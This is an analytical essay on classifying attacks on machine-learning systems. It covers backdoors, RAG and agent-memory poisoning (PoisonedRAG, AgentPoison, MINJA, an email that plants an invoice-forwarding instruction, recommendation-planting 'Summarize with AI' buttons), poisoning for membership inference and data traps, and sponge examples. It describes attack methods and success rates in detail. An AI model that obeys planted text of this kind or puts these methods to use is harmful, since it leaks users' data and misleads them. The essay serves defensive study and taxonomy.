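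Khaddaj and colleagues say that the tennis ball would count as a backdoor attack by most definitions. That is true of definitions based only on the finished model's behavior. If a backdoor must also be inserted by an attacker, the hat is a backdoor, but the tennis ball is evasion because the attacker did nothing before deployment. This distinction is clear, but it depends on the model's history, which an incident investigator may not know. Someone with only the dataset and the classifier could find both the hat and the tennis ball but could not tell which one an attacker put there. An incident record should therefore allow "unknown" as an entry for insertion.

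Researchers have made two attempts to find a difference in the model itself. Gao and colleagues compare triggers with universal adversarial patches, which they call "ghost" backdoors. These patches are patterns that fool a model with no backdoor on almost any input. An attacker can choose any trigger, whereas a patch has to be fitted to the model, and triggers usually succeed more often. An investigator would see these only as differences of degree, and a natural feature such as a tennis ball doesn't look like an artificial patch anyway.

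*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) draws a sharper contrast between planted and natural weaknesses. Anyone may discover and exploit a natural weakness, but only someone with a secret key can exploit the paper's planted backdoors. The backdoors also require a much smaller change to the input. For an input of *d* numbers, the change is about *d* to the power of some small ε, compared with about the square root of *d* for natural weaknesses. If *d* is 10,000 and ε is 0.1, that is roughly 2.5 against 100. These differences don't help an investigator without the key detect a backdoor, because the backdoored model looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Planted and natural weaknesses differ here in who knows about them, which belongs on the knowledge axis.

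Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make some assumption, and they propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set contains one more such example. To estimate this for a planted red square, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a collection of small images. The motive for the assumption is sensible, since any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own. But a detector based on this assumption flags the strongest feature whether an attacker planted it or it occurs naturally in the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this result in their discussion of defences, but it is equally relevant to where their taxonomy draws the line between poisoning and evasion.

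### Backdoors that owners plant

Model owners sometimes backdoor their own models. Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed this as a watermark. The owner trains the model to give unlikely answers to a secret set of inputs, and if a suspected copy gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of theft. Gao and colleagues list further uses, such as setting a trap for people who try to craft adversarial examples, and checking whether a company has deleted someone's data. *Buster* (2024) uses a backdoor to stop an image generator from producing sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures, with requests for such pictures as the triggers. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) benchmarks beneficial uses of backdoors in language models.

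A model's owner plants a watermark during training and triggers it with a query in deployment, just as an attacker does with a malicious backdoor. The difference is that the owner has the right to change the model, so the watermark isn't an attack under Howard and Longstaff's definition, which requires an unauthorised result. Permission can be unclear, for instance if a vendor sells a watermarked model without telling the buyer. Someone who finds hidden behaviour in a downloaded model still has to find out who planted it and whether the model's users agreed to it.

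## Is planting text in an AI agent's memory poisoning or prompt injection?

A backdoor lasts because the attacker has changed the model or the program that runs it. Many language model systems also store text outside the model and read it back later. An attacker who adds a sentence to that store can change the system's behavior for weeks without changing the model. Researchers often call this memory poisoning, although the NIST taxonomy defines poisoning as altering training data or parameters, and a planted sentence alters neither. Others call it prompt injection, in which a language model reads text as input and wrongly follows it as an instruction, but some of the best-known attacks on stored text contain no instruction.

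### Retrieval and memory

A language model can use only what it learned in training and what its input contains. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the input. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieval system as a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the retriever converts it the same way, picks the few texts whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's input with the question.

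An agent's long-term memory often works similarly, except that the agent writes the entries as it works. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an entry can be added. Someone may tell the agent to remember something, or the agent may have a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. It may also summarise a long conversation when it runs out of room, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill. The model decides what to keep in every case except the first, where someone dictates the entry.

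### From one email to every invoice

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what memory adds to an attack. An attacker sends an email containing an instruction, disguised as the user's own preference, to copy outgoing invoices to a certain address. The agent reads the email while doing another task. Without memory, it might leak one invoice, but with memory it may save the instruction as a preference when the session ends. The next time the user asks it to send an invoice, the retriever finds the saved preference, because it is about invoices, and adds it to the input. The agent then sends a copy to the attacker, who has done nothing since sending the email.

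As with a backdoor, the attacker plants the text before it takes effect, and the attack can fail at any point in between. Yang and colleagues measured each step in five memory systems. They added one malicious passage to the result of a tool call in the first of a series of tasks, then let an agent built on the model GPT-5.6 Luna continue through the series. Four of the systems stored some version of the passage in at least about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, stored it in 61%.

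The systems did not always retrieve a passage they had stored. Graphiti stored it almost every time but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks, because its search returns facts about how things are related and can leave out the original wording. Across the five systems, 14.5–45.7% of runs had at least one later task in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. When Yang and colleagues had another model rewrite the passage to suit each memory system, the range rose to 30.1–71.0%.

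If the agent recalls the planted text and acts on it, it may also write an account of that session into memory that repeats the instruction. Deleting the original entry could therefore leave copies behind.

### False facts, false examples and a misled agent

The passage in the invoice example gives the agent instructions, but Zou and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need them. They wanted a system to give a false answer to a chosen question, such as "Tim Cook" when a user asks who runs OpenAI. For this to work, the retriever must select the planted text for that question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. They had a language model write a short, plausible passage in which Tim Cook leaves Apple for OpenAI, so that the system's model would give the false answer. They then put the question in front of the passage so that the retriever would select it, since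 no text resembles a question more closely than the question itself.

The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions when the database held five such texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones. The attack worked despite the size of the database because the retriever picked only five texts at a time, and nearly all of them were the attacker's. The success rate fell when the retriever picked more than five. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

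Zou and colleagues also planted an instruction telling the model to output the false answer whenever it received the question. This worked for 62% of questions on the same database, but the retriever selected these texts less often than the false passages. On a second database, where it selected both kinds almost every time, the instruction worked for 93% of questions and the false passage for 99%. Once a text is in the input, it may therefore matter little whether it contains an instruction or a false claim.

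Many agents look up records of similar past tasks and imitate them. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added 20 false records to the roughly 23,000 used by a driving agent. Each false record ended in a sudden stop and contained a trigger of six tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers chose the trigger so that any request containing it gets an embedding close to those of the false records and far from those of ordinary requests. The agent drives normally until a request contains the trigger, then retrieves the false records and copies them.

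In tests on three kinds of agent, the trigger caused the agent to retrieve only planted records 81.2% of the time, and the attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, 62.6% of the time. The paper's abstract puts average attack success above 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure. Chen and colleagues call this a backdoor, and it behaves like one, although nobody trained the model to respond to the trigger.

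They assume that the attacker can add records to the store directly. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises that kind of assumption as impractical. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops it. In its attack, called MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. In one test, the attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data.

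The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now saved under B, so the agent should look there. The agent follows this claim in its reasoning and stores the question and the reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the added claim, and the agent keeps reasoning the same way because it retrieves its earlier records as examples. Eventually, the memory holds an ordinary question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent finds that record and imitates it. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the victims' queries then went wrong.

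### Where these results stand

These rates depend heavily on what else the memory contains. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 62% of trials when the memory started empty, but in 6.67% when it held six earlier records, two of them correct answers about the victim patient. Those correct records resembled the doctor's question more closely than the malicious ones did, so they displaced malicious records from the three that the agent retrieved. When the agent retrieved ten records instead, they again included malicious ones, and the success rate rose to 38%.

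Sunil and colleagues used a single pair of patients, and their agent compared questions by counting the letters it would have to change to turn one into the other, which is cruder than comparing embeddings. Dong and colleagues had found a similar drop on one medical dataset, where the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100. On another medical dataset and a shopping task, the success rate stayed above 80%.

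Newer models and memory systems show the same dependence. When Yang and colleagues first filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attacker's behaviour appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks. It never appeared in one system, Letta, but in another, Memora, it appeared at least once in 45.2% of runs. A single occurrence may be enough for an attacker, for example if it leaks an invoice.

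An agent's design also affects how often planted text influences later sessions. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model. Hermes loads its memory into every session, and 64.7% of the malicious entries it stored influenced a later session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to, and its figure was 17.4%.

### Companies that plant recommendations

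Microsoft (2026) reported a milder version of the attack in everyday use. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in. Some of these requests also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future conversations. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons advertises them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

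Microsoft counted attempts, and says their success varied between assistants and over time. Its report therefore shows that companies have tried to plant recommendations, but not how many assistants now hold one.

Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning" but files it under two techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems: prompt injection, which gets the request carried out, and memory poisoning, which makes its effect persist. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the same practice as a new prompt injection method.

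### The case for each label

The argument for calling these attacks poisoning is that the harm comes from stored data the attacker corrupted earlier, as it does when someone mislabels a training set. The user's own request, such as asking the agent to send an invoice, is harmless, and the attacker may no longer be active when the user makes it. Dash and colleagues add that many planted entries look like ordinary facts, whereas prompt injection relies on commands that a reader could spot.

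Yang and colleagues' results give this argument some support. With the original passage, the agent obeyed more often in the session where it first read the text than in later tasks. With the rewritten passage, it obeyed more often in later tasks in all five systems. In A-MEM, for example, it obeyed in 19.4% of first sessions and 44.0% of later tasks. The rewrite was meant to work in later tasks, so this change is expected, but it shows that an attacker can design text that works mainly after the agent has stored it.

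On the other hand, the attack doesn't change the model. A planted entry does nothing until the system puts it in the input, and then it works like any prompt injection, because the model follows a stranger's text as if it came from the user. Yang and colleagues treat the attack as a prompt injection that memory prolongs. Storage alone can't make an attack poisoning, either. A malicious email may sit in an inbox for a month before an agent reads it, and most people would still call that prompt injection.

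An agent treats an email as text from another person, but it treats a memory entry as information it already has. Despite this difference, an attack can fit one label, both or neither, because "prompt injection" describes how a text gets a model to act, while "memory poisoning" describes where the attacker's change stays. The label "prompt injection" also does not identify what the attacker wants, since Vassilev and colleagues list it under four different attacker goals.

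| Attack | Does the planted text give an instruction? | Does it stay after the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Email to an agent without memory | yes | no |
| Email to an agent with memory | yes | yes |
| PoisonedRAG | no, it states a falsehood | yes |
| AgentPoison | no, it gives a false example | yes |
| MINJA | at first, but not in the final record | yes |
| "Summarize with AI" button | yes, as part of the user's own request | yes, if the assistant saves it |

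Under strict definitions, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison are neither poisoning, because they involve no training, nor prompt injection, because they involve no instruction. A reviewer who must choose one label needs a further rule. For example, in categorizing 284 attacks on agents, *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reserves the memory category for attacks that could not work without the stored text.

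### Which defence does each label suggest?

Someone who classifies the invoice attack as prompt injection will try to keep instructions separate from data, or to detect instructions where only data belongs. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to inspect incoming text. It caught 84.4% of attacks with telltale signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those without. One of the harder examples was a document stating that Wi-Fi users normally re-enter their passwords at a certain web address. It contains no command to detect, and an agent could reasonably save it as office policy.

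Separating instructions from data also fails when the attacker's text arrives as an instruction. The "Summarize with AI" button puts its text in the box where the user types, and the MINJA attacker is a user, so in both cases the model is right to treat the text as a request. The faults are in a link that enters text on behalf of the person who clicks it and in a memory that lets one user's requests affect another's answers.

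Treating the attack as poisoning suggests checking what the agent writes to memory. Sunil and colleagues tried this by giving each candidate entry a trust score, based partly on a language model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, the check rejected all 23 candidates and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with the highest possible score, 54 of them malicious. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing checks of this kind perform much worse when the harm is less direct, for example when an entry stays dormant until a certain context comes up. Checks that examine one entry at a time also can't easily catch a sentence that is harmless by itself.

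Recording where each memory entry came from is a more promising measure, which Dash and colleagues recommend but did not test. The agent could then refuse to treat a sentence from a stranger's email as the user's preference, however plausible it sounds. This measure protects memory by preserving the distinction between instructions and data, so it counts as a defense against both poisoning and prompt injection. It would help with the button only if the record also showed that a link, not the user, had supplied the words.

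Much of the variation in the experiments arises during recall, which neither label highlights. In the tests above, attacks were less successful when the agent retrieved fewer entries or searched its memory only when a task called for it. But these limits also keep the agent from recalling useful information. Simple changes to the search may not be enough either. When Zou and colleagues reworded each question before looking up texts, their attack still succeeded for 87% of questions, down from 97%.

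### Does poisoning require training?

NIST's definition gives a clear answer as long as memory and training data are separate. But if the company running the invoice agent trains its next model on stored conversations, the planted instruction becomes training data and the attack becomes poisoning by the strict definition. The attacker has done nothing new and may never find out. As with the spam filter that retrains every week, the category depends on what someone else later does with the data.

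This could happen with existing products. Dong and colleagues mention a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which they take to mean that users share their saved memories. The name suggests that OpenAI trains on users' data more than that users can draw on each other's memories. One planted sentence would probably change little in a model trained on millions of conversations, but a button on a popular website could put the same sentence into thousands of those conversations.

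Skills also blur the definition, because an agent that writes its own procedures learns from experience without any training. Dash and colleagues describe how Hermes revises a skill after using it and treats every step that ran without an error as sound. If an attacker has slipped in a step, later revisions build on it. In their tests, 58.3% of attempts to plant such a step succeeded, and 61.7% of the planted skills affected a later session. The agent's past data changes its future behaviour, as training does, but its parameters stay the same.

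One response is to widen "poisoning" to cover any corrupted data that a system relies on later. This matches how many researchers already use the word, and it gives PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison a category. But it also covers the unread email, and it groups together attacks that require different cleanup. An operator can remove a planted memory by deleting the entry and its copies. Once a model has trained on the entry, deleting it no longer helps, and the operator may have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

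It is therefore more useful to keep the narrow definition and separately record where the attacker's change is now: in the input of one session, in a store or in the parameters. If the company later trains on its stored conversations, the investigator adds "parameters" to the record and keeps "store", because the agent may still be able to recall the old entry.

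## Does poisoning violate integrity, availability or privacy?

Poisoning a model can cause different kinds of harm. A poisoned spam filter may deliver spam, block a customer's order, or help the attacker find out whose mail was in its training data. The axis for violated properties is meant to separate these outcomes, but it does so unreliably, partly because researchers use "availability" in two senses and partly because an attacker may cause one kind of damage to achieve another.

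### Two meanings of availability

In ordinary computer security, an attack on availability stops people from getting timely and reliable service, for example by flooding a website with requests until it no longer responds. Barreno and colleagues also want to keep attackers from interfering with a system's normal operation, but they identify availability attacks by the errors a classifier makes. They write that such attacks cause denial of service, "usually via false positives", such as an invoice in the spam folder. Integrity violations come from false negatives, such as spam in the inbox.

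The two senses nearly coincide for a spam filter because it controls which messages people see. If it blocks an invoice, the recipient doesn't get it. The senses differ for a model that doesn't control access to anything. If an attacker poisons a model that names birds in photographs, users still get answers immediately, but more of the answers are wrong. Machine learning researchers often call this an availability attack too, using "availability" to mean the model's overall accuracy.

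The NIST taxonomy uses both senses of availability. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown in the ordinary sense, but their availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs "in order to effectively prevent its use". That phrase links the two senses, since a sufficiently degraded model is unusable. The link is weak when the damage is moderate or unnoticed. A bird classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% is still worth using, and people who don't know about the drop will keep using it.

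One of their examples fits neither sense well. Software that monitors industrial plants for attacks often retrains on data from daily operation, because normal readings drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector retrains, so that it later misses a real attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as availability poisoning. But the detector still responds on time, and the attacker wants to cause false negatives, which Barreno and colleagues would count as an integrity violation.

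### One poisoned filter, three categories

Even a single poisoned filter can change category when its operator adjusts the threshold for blocking messages. Many filters score each message and block those above the threshold. In an invented example, a filter receives 500 spam messages and 500 ordinary ones, and makes 15 mistakes. An attacker then poisons it so that 200 of the spam messages and 200 of the ordinary ones get scores spread evenly over the same range. No threshold can now separate these two groups, so the operator can only choose between letting more spam through and blocking more ordinary messages.

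| Filter | Spam delivered | Ordinary mail blocked | Accuracy | Violation, by type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 10 | 5 | 98.5% | none |
| Poisoned, low threshold | 10 | 205 | 78.5% | availability |
| Poisoned, middle threshold | 110 | 105 | 78.5% | both |
| Poisoned, high threshold | 210 | 5 | 78.5% | integrity |

The attacker does the same thing in the last three rows. If the category depends on the type of error, the operator's setting determines whether the attack was on integrity or availability. If it depends on overall accuracy, all three are availability attacks. Readers can apply either definition if an incident report gives both error counts, but not if it gives only a label or only the accuracy.

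### A dictionary in the spam folder

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in the same Berkeley group, describes the best-known experiment on poisoning a spam filter. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives, and that the attacker's messages enter the training data correctly labelled as spam. The attacker therefore can't train the filter to treat spam as harmless, but can train it to treat ordinary words as suspicious, most simply by sending emails that contain an entire English dictionary.

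SpamBayes begins by giving each word *w* a score between 0 and 1:

*P*(*w*) = *N*<sub>H</sub> *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) / (*N*<sub>H</sub> *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) + *N*<sub>S</sub> *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*))

Here *N*<sub>S</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of spam and ordinary emails in the training data, and *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word. If there are 5,000 emails of each kind, a fairly rare word, such as "gasket", that appears in 2 spam messages and 10 ordinary ones has a score of 0.17. If the attacker adds 101 dictionary emails, the score rises to 0.91. The filter then smooths these scores and combines the most significant ones into a score for the whole message, so an ordinary email full of such words looks like spam.

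Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of emails based on the archive of the energy company Enron. With 10,000 training emails, half of them spam, adding 101 attack emails (1% of the messages) made the filter too inaccurate to be worth keeping for most users. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and misspellings. However, a defender might well notice the length of the attack emails. At 2% of the messages, those built from the Usenet list contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together.

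SpamBayes can also mark a message "unsure". Nelson and colleagues regard this as nearly as bad for a legitimate email as blocking it, because the user has to look through the doubtful messages. If an attacker made the filter mark every message "unsure", the filter would never wrongly call an email spam or harmless, but it would save users no time. Anyone who counted only false positives would miss this loss of availability.

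They also tried to block particular messages. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam full of words that a rival's bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the rival's products and staff. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of a message's words was enough to change the filter's answer for 60% of the 20 targeted messages. They call this a targeted availability attack because a legitimate message doesn't arrive. The NIST taxonomy classifies the same attack as targeted poisoning, which it counts as an integrity violation.

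The dictionary attack is hard to classify because of the attacker's purpose. One motive Nelson and colleagues describe is to make the filter so annoying that the victim turns it off and sees the attacker's advertisements. The immediate damage is blocked mail, but the aim is delivered spam, which belongs to the opposite category on the Berkeley axis. Spammers can also pursue that aim directly. Vassilev and colleagues describe large campaigns, from around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's filter so that it would let their later malicious mail through.

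### A backdoor that produces gibberish

The trigger in the road sign backdoor made a model give a particular wrong answer, but a backdoor can also make a language model stop giving meaningful answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted such backdoors to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an unrealistic number of documents for a large model.

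They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and twice the usual amount of clean data, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

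They measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

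Souly and colleagues poison a model so that it writes gibberish when a prompt contains a trigger, and they call this a denial-of-service attack. The model still responds promptly and writes normally when the trigger is absent, so whether people lose access to anything depends on what the trigger is. If it is a random string that only the attacker knows, nobody else gets gibberish. If it is the name of a bank, everyone loses the ability to ask the model about that bank. Vassilev and colleagues cite useless output in response to a trigger phrase as an example of targeted poisoning, so they treat as an integrity violation what Souly and colleagues treat as an availability attack.

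The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during the first stage of training, without further training for a specific task, so their choice isn't evidence that attackers want it. They used the same method to plant a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Switching to German is most naturally an integrity violation, while complying with forbidden requests belongs under misuse, NIST's fourth goal for generative systems. An investigator therefore can't infer which property a backdoor violates just from knowing that someone planted it.

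Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a finished product. In the German test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. More complicated behaviours, such as harmful actions by an agent in a particular situation, might need more poisoned examples.

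### Mislabelled copies that expose a record

Poisoning can also help an attacker learn about other people's data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can add some examples to a training set and later query the finished model. The attacker has a record, such as a photograph or a patient's file, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. This is called membership inference, and it can do harm by itself, for instance by revealing a patient's diagnosis when everyone in the training data has the same disease.

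The attacker needs the original record's presence in the owner's data to change the model's behaviour as much as possible. Adding many correct copies of the record would not achieve this, because the model would memorise the copies and be confident about the record whether or not the owner's data contained it.

The simplest case is a classifier that finds the five training examples closest to an input and returns their majority label. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular picture of a ship is in the training data. The attacker adds four copies of it, two labelled "ship" and two labelled "truck", and one slightly altered copy labelled "truck". If the original is in the training data, the five closest examples are the original and the four exact copies, and the majority is "ship", three to two. If it is absent, the altered copy takes the fifth place and the majority is "truck",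 three to two. The attacker can therefore find out whether the picture was in the training data by asking the classifier to label it.

A similar trick works on neural networks, although they don't count votes like this. If the attacker adds several copies of the picture with the same wrong label, the network learns that the picture is not a ship. A single correctly labelled original contradicts what the network learned from the copies, so it has an unusually strong effect. For one ship picture, a network's confidence in the right label was between 99.98% and 100% if it hadn't trained on the original and between 99.99% and 100% if it had. After the researchers added 16 mislabelled copies, the ranges were 0–2.4% without the original and 0.4–28.5% with it. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the network had trained on the original.

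Tramèr and colleagues used a standard dataset of small images to measure how much poisoning helps an attacker identify which pictures were in a model's training data. When the attack was set to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the pictures that were not in the training data, it found 7% of those that were. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each targeted picture raised this to 59%. The relative increase was largest for pictures that had been nearly impossible to detect. For the safest 5%, four copies raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%.

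In another test, the researchers hid a six-digit number in a language model's training text. An attacker who used the model to rank the possible numbers needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it. When the attacker had also added 64 poisoned sentences to the training text, the median fell to 230.

An attacker who contributes much more data can expose everybody else's records at once. This could happen if two hospitals train a model together and use cryptography to hide their records from each other. In a simulation with images, the attacker supplied half the data and gave every example the same label. The attacker could then identify 16% of the other party's records, up from 9%, again while wrongly identifying 0.1% of absent records. Cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the attacker follows the agreed procedure with bad data.

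In the ship example, the attacker damages integrity in order to breach privacy, because the network becomes almost certain that the ship is something else. The wrong answer helps the attacker only because it makes the original stand out. Targeting 250 pictures at once also lowered the model's overall accuracy from 92% to 88%, which some researchers would call a loss of availability.

### Models that store their users' data

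An attacker may also publish a poisoned model and wait for someone to fine-tune it on private data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered models so that fine-tuning writes some of the private examples into the parameters, where the attacker can read them.

The method relies on how neural networks learn. One unit of a network multiplies an input *x* by its weights *w*, adds a number *b*, and passes on the result if it is positive. If training on *x* lowers *b* by some amount *s*, it lowers *w* by *s* times *x*. An attacker who knows the values of *w* and *b* before and after training can therefore recover *x*, the private example, by dividing the change in *w* by the change in *b*.

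Normally, thousands of later examples would change the same weights and obscure the first. Feng and Tramèr therefore built units that work only once, which they call data traps. Each trap responds to only a few inputs, and its output is amplified so strongly that the model almost always misclassifies the first example that activates it. Training corrects the mistake with a large weight change that stores the example and switches the trap off. If the model classifies the example correctly, the trap stays active and later examples corrupt its contents. With *C* possible classes, this happens about once in *C* attempts.

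They recovered dozens of images and sentences from models they had fine-tuned on small datasets. The recovered images were grey and slightly uneven but recognisable, and some of the sentences were nearly perfect. This version of the attack requires access to the fine-tuned parameters. An attacker who can only query the model can set a trap for one known record, then compare the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning to determine with certainty whether the record was used.

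The traps lowered the models' accuracy, and some fine-tuning runs failed. Feng and Tramèr report results from the runs that worked, assuming that a victim would try again after a failure. They also assume that the victim fine-tunes all the parameters, though many people train only a small part of a model to save computing power.

Another 2024 paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, describes a simpler attack that makes membership inference more precise on image and language models. It suggests that developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the file they are computed from, so that users could detect a modified copy of a well-known model. A checksum protects integrity in the ordinary sense, and here it would also protect the privacy of people whose data a user later trains the model on.

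Whether a data trap violates integrity depends on the definition. The attacker has altered the model's parameters, which violates integrity in the ordinary sense. Vassilev and colleagues also require that the model give the outputs the attacker wants. A model may still classify new pictures well after its trap has been triggered, so by their definition the attack violates only privacy.

Their treatment of poisoning doesn't fully allow for this. For predictive systems, they say poisoning can violate availability or integrity, but don't mention privacy. Yet they describe attackers who poison training data to learn general facts about it, such as the share of people with some sensitive characteristic. Their diagram for generative systems handles this better because it repeats some techniques under several goals, with an explanation that attackers can use them for different ends.

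### Recording damage and aim separately

Several of these attacks are easier to describe if a record has one column for the immediate damage and another for the final aim. This follows Howard and Longstaff, who separated an attack's result from the attacker's objective.

| Attack | Immediate damage | Final aim |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary emails | the filter blocks ordinary mail | get the victim to turn the filter off |
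| Words from a rival's bid | the filter blocks one message | win the contract |
| Gibberish backdoor | useless output after the trigger | depends on the attacker |
| Mislabelled copies | wrong answers about one record, which also becomes easier to detect | learn whether the record was in the training data |
| Data traps | the parameters store private examples | obtain the examples |

One objection is that investigators often don't know the attacker's final aim. Someone who finds eight copies of a ship picture labelled "truck" can't tell whether the attacker wanted the model to misread the ship or to reveal that the original was in the training data. The poisoned examples could be identical in both cases, since Vassilev and colleagues describe the same kind of mislabelling as an effective way to change a model's answer about a chosen input. Logs of later queries might help, but an attacker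 who wants a wrong answer may also query the model about the ship to check that the attack worked.

This is a good reason to leave the second column blank, as Howard and Longstaff's scheme allows, but not to merge the columns. Whatever the attacker wanted, the investigator can still record the damage and test whether the poisoned model exposes the ship picture to membership inference. However, counts of attackers' aims would cover only the cases where investigators discovered them, and these may not be typical. A spammer's aim becomes obvious when the advertisements arrive, while someone who quietly learns that a patient was in a medical study may leave no sign of that aim.

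The immediate damage is also a better guide to detection than the attacker's aim. Vassilev and colleagues say that monitoring a model's accuracy usually reveals poisoning that degrades the model on all inputs. But a few mislabelled copies of one picture barely change accuracy, so defences that limit any single example's influence on a model are more useful against them. Differential privacy does this by capping each example's effect on training and adding random noise. Tramèr and colleagues say it would prevent their attack, and Vassilev and colleagues list it as a defence against targeted poisoning, so it could help whatever the attacker's aim.

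Differential privacy depends on a setting called the privacy budget, which limits how much the finished model can reveal about whether any one record was used in training. Developers often choose a large budget because they expect the real leakage to be far below the limit. When Feng and Tramèr planted a trap for one record, the leakage came close to the limit. A budget that seems safe for a model that hasn't been tampered with may therefore be too large for one downloaded from an untrusted source.

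## Are attacks that only slow a model down availability attacks?

A gibberish backdoor makes a language model's output useless without slowing the model down. Other attacks do roughly the opposite. The model still works, and may even answer correctly, but takes longer or uses more energy than it should. Researchers usually classify these as availability attacks, where availability means timely and reliable service rather than overall accuracy. This classification makes sense when people have to wait, but it is harder to defend when everyone gets a correct answer on time and the model only costs more to run.

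### Two ways to waste computation

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed that a neural network can use very different amounts of time and energy to process inputs of the same size. They called the inputs that use the most "sponge examples" and found two ways to build them.

Some attacks exploit specialised chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, which contribute nothing to the result. In a typical image classifier, many of the units' outputs, called activations, are zero for any given picture. A sponge image leaves few activations at zero, so the chip has little to skip.

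The other way to slow a model down exploits the variable length of text. A language model first splits its input into tokens, and familiar words need fewer tokens. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" takes 4 tokens, a version with one typing error takes 7, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes takes 16. A translation model then writes its output one token at a time, running a new round of computation for each, until it produces a marker that ends the text. An input that delays this marker can therefore require a lot of computation.

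An attacker can find such inputs without knowing anything about the model's internals. Shumailov and colleagues started with a pool of random texts, measured the time or energy the model used on each, and kept the tenth that used the most. They combined and altered these texts to make a new pool and repeated the process.

### Early results

For one English-to-German translation model, 15-character sponge examples raised energy use on a graphics processor by a factor of 28 and processing time by a factor of 24. A model that only classified sentences as grammatical or not used at most about twice its normal energy, because its output was short. For image classifiers, the increase was 1–3%, estimated with a simulated chip that skips zeros. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) reports that much simpler attacks, based on pictures with uniform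 surfaces, have a similar effect and take a fraction of the time to compute.

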